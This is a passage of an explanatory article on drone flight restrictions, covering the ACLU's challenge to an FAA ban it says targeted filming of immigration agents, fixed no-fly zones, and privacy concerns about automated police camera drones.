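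The government cited safety as its reason. *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2026), which supports Levine, describes an official record of only four pages, consisting of the notice and an email thread about strengthening drone restrictions. An FAA employee later said the aim was to protect "the flying public" by warning drone pilots to keep away, and acknowledged that the April advisory did this more effectively. That explanation is a poor justification for a ban that made pilots more likely to lose their drones.

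The ACLU argues that the ban was really meant to stop people from filming immigration agents. It came nine days after bystanders filmed an agent shooting and killing Renee Good in Minneapolis. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had described filming agents as violence. In 2014, recordings obtained by the Associated Press revealed that an earlier flight ban, over protests in Ferguson, Missouri, was meant to keep the media out.

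The recordings are direct evidence of motive for the Ferguson flight ban, while the evidence for the 2026 ban is circumstantial. A federal court in Los Angeles found extensive evidence that immigration agents had retaliated against people who filmed them, and in 2026 an appeals court upheld the main part of its ruling. That case concerned agents' conduct on the ground, but it makes the ACLU's explanation of the 2026 flight ban more plausible.

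The documented harm of the ban is that journalists stopped flying drones. Levine, for example, did not fly any during the biggest local story in years. The ACLU's brief does not cite any case in which agents shot down a journalist's drone under the ban.

The case against the FAA's drone flight ban was still before the federal appeals court in Washington on 21 September 2026, and no court had yet ruled on the ban (Cope, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction That Criminalized Recording*). The ban is no longer in force, but the ACLU argues that the case still matters because the FAA could reimpose it or penalise people who flew drones while it applied.

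Levine could lose the First Amendment claim. If the court finds that the ban was meant to suppress reporting, the government must meet the strictest constitutional test. If it finds that the purpose was safety, it may ask only whether the ban restricted much more newsgathering than necessary, which it probably did.

But another appeals court, in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024), held that limits on where drones may fly don't raise a First Amendment issue. The ACLU considers that decision a mistake, and the court in Washington doesn't have to follow it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a First Amendment challenge to Michigan's ban on using drones to find shot game, according to Law360's *High Court Leaves Intact Mich. Drone Hunting Restrictions*. Its refusal doesn't settle the question for journalists.

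### Fixed zones and the press

A fixed zone is much fairer to pilots because they can look it up. On 16 October 2026 the government banned unauthorised drone flights up to 400 feet within one nautical mile of the Mexican border. Newsroom America's *DHS, DOT and Department of War Impose Drone Flight Restriction Along Southern* (2026) reports that the aims include protecting federal staff and countering drug cartels. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the ban would give commanders "greater decision space", since they would have fewer lawful flights to sort through.

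A reporter can easily comply with this ban but can't film border agents from the air without permission. How much the ban restricts the press therefore depends on how readily officials grant permission, and whether they grant it for critical as well as favourable coverage.

Fixed zones also affect people who seem to have had no hostile purpose. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a Texas man who faced charges after trying to film a church in Houston.

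The number of fixed zones may soon grow, because the FAA has proposed letting certain facilities, including chemical plants, data centres and private prisons, apply for drone bans over their property. In *Flight Restrictions Threaten to Smother Drone Journalism* (Stanley, 2026), the ACLU accepts that some sites need protection but points out that companies with something to hide have the strongest reason to apply. An amateur's drone in Texas revealed pig's blood flowing from a slaughterhouse into a waterway, and in April 2025 a Reuters drone filmed detainees at an immigration centre spelling out "SOS" with their bodies.

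The ACLU, with EFF and two other groups, wants the FAA to:

- weigh the value of journalism before it grants a ban;
- define more precisely the "debilitating" harm that would justify one;
- limit the number of bans, so that the sky doesn't become a confusing patchwork.

FDD (2026), a security think tank, warns in its comments to the FAA that a drone on general sale can quickly map a power station's transformers, control buildings and guard posts, and that an attacker can fit the same model with explosives. This is a good reason to restrict flights over a major substation, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict them over a slaughterhouse. Even if a ban let reporters apply for permission to fly, guards would still get a list of the flights to expect.

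### Police drones that launch from docks

Police also use drones with cameras to watch people on the ground. During the World Cup, Dallas police had nine drones that launched from docks, boxes that house and recharge them. The drones helped officers find the pilots of intruding aircraft. A drone can look behind a building or across a park before a patrol car arrives.

A camera drone that only searches for a pilot doesn't stop anyone's aircraft, so no certified operator has to command it. It also doesn't intercept signals, so the 180-day limit doesn't cover its video. State law and local policy have to set those rules instead.

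Texas makes it an offence to photograph a person or private property from a drone with the intent to conduct surveillance. The law makes exceptions for public property and the people on it, and for police who have a warrant or are pursuing someone they suspect of a felony. Dallas officers could therefore search a street or a public park for a pilot with a drone of their own. A pilot in a private garden is a harder case, because breaking a flight ban is often only a misdemeanour, which the exception for pursuit doesn't cover.

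The same Texas law restricts reporters and has no general exception for journalism. The press photographers challenged it in the *McCraw* case and lost. Police in Dallas may therefore be able to film from the air when a journalist could not.

### When detection and patrol never stop

Automation could connect these systems. When a receiver detected a drone, software would launch a camera drone from its dock to find the pilot, while another program looked up the detected drone's serial number. Police could have the registered owner's name and a picture of the pilot before any officer had decided the flight was worth investigating. The police rule requires a human command to intercept a drone, but not to launch the camera drone.

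False alarms would then affect privacy as well as safety. A camera drone that records a strip 200 metres wide on a three-kilometre flight films 0.6 square kilometres. Ten false alarms a day would therefore add six square kilometres of footage, much of it perhaps of people's homes. Police could avoid most of this by starting the recording only when the drone arrives.

Continuous detection also lets police link one person's separate flights. Someone who films immigration raids twice a week would make about 51 flights in 180 days, and a record of where they stood each time could reveal where they work and whom they meet. Police are supposed to delete these signals if the flights were harmless, but someone has to classify every flight first. Automatic deletion would protect privacy better than relying on a busy officer, as long as the software didn't label harmless flights as threats.

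When detection runs for more than 30 days, police must check at least every three months that it is still proportionate and that deletions are on schedule. They may review a whole programme at once instead of each site separately, which could make a single badly configured receiver easy to miss.

Courts have been more sceptical of long-term tracking than of brief observation. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location records. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of planes that photographed most of the city during the day, because police could use the images to reconstruct people's movements. Nine drones record far less than those planes did, and a drone's controller reveals its owner's position only during flights. The legal risk would grow if police flew constant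 patrols and stored all the video.

Anne Toomey McKenna, a privacy lawyer, argued in an article that Techdirt republished in July 2026 that the drone threat had helped justify a wider expansion of surveillance at the World Cup. The federal government spent more than $1 billion on the tournament's security, though that figure covers bomb squads and much else besides surveillance. The spending is also a concern because a city that has paid for cameras and receivers has good reason to keep using them after the tournament.

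The ACLU called for transparency, limits and oversight of automated patrols in October 2025. Zoldi's *Security in the Face of Autonomous Threats* reports replies from two companies that sell security services or equipment. Thomas Keary of Titan Protection described a "virtual blind", software that stops a camera from looking beyond a client's property. This suits a car dealership, but police searching for a drone pilot don't know in advance whose property they need to see.

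Curtis Walters of the radar maker Echodyne pointed out that radar tracks objects without identifying anyone, but acknowledged that other sensors can identify the pilot. Once police combine radar with those sensors, the anonymity of radar tracking offers little protection. Zoldi recommends limits on what agencies collect, how long they keep it and who sees it. A police force could adopt such limits for its patrol drones now, starting with the 180-day limit that already applies to intercepted signals.
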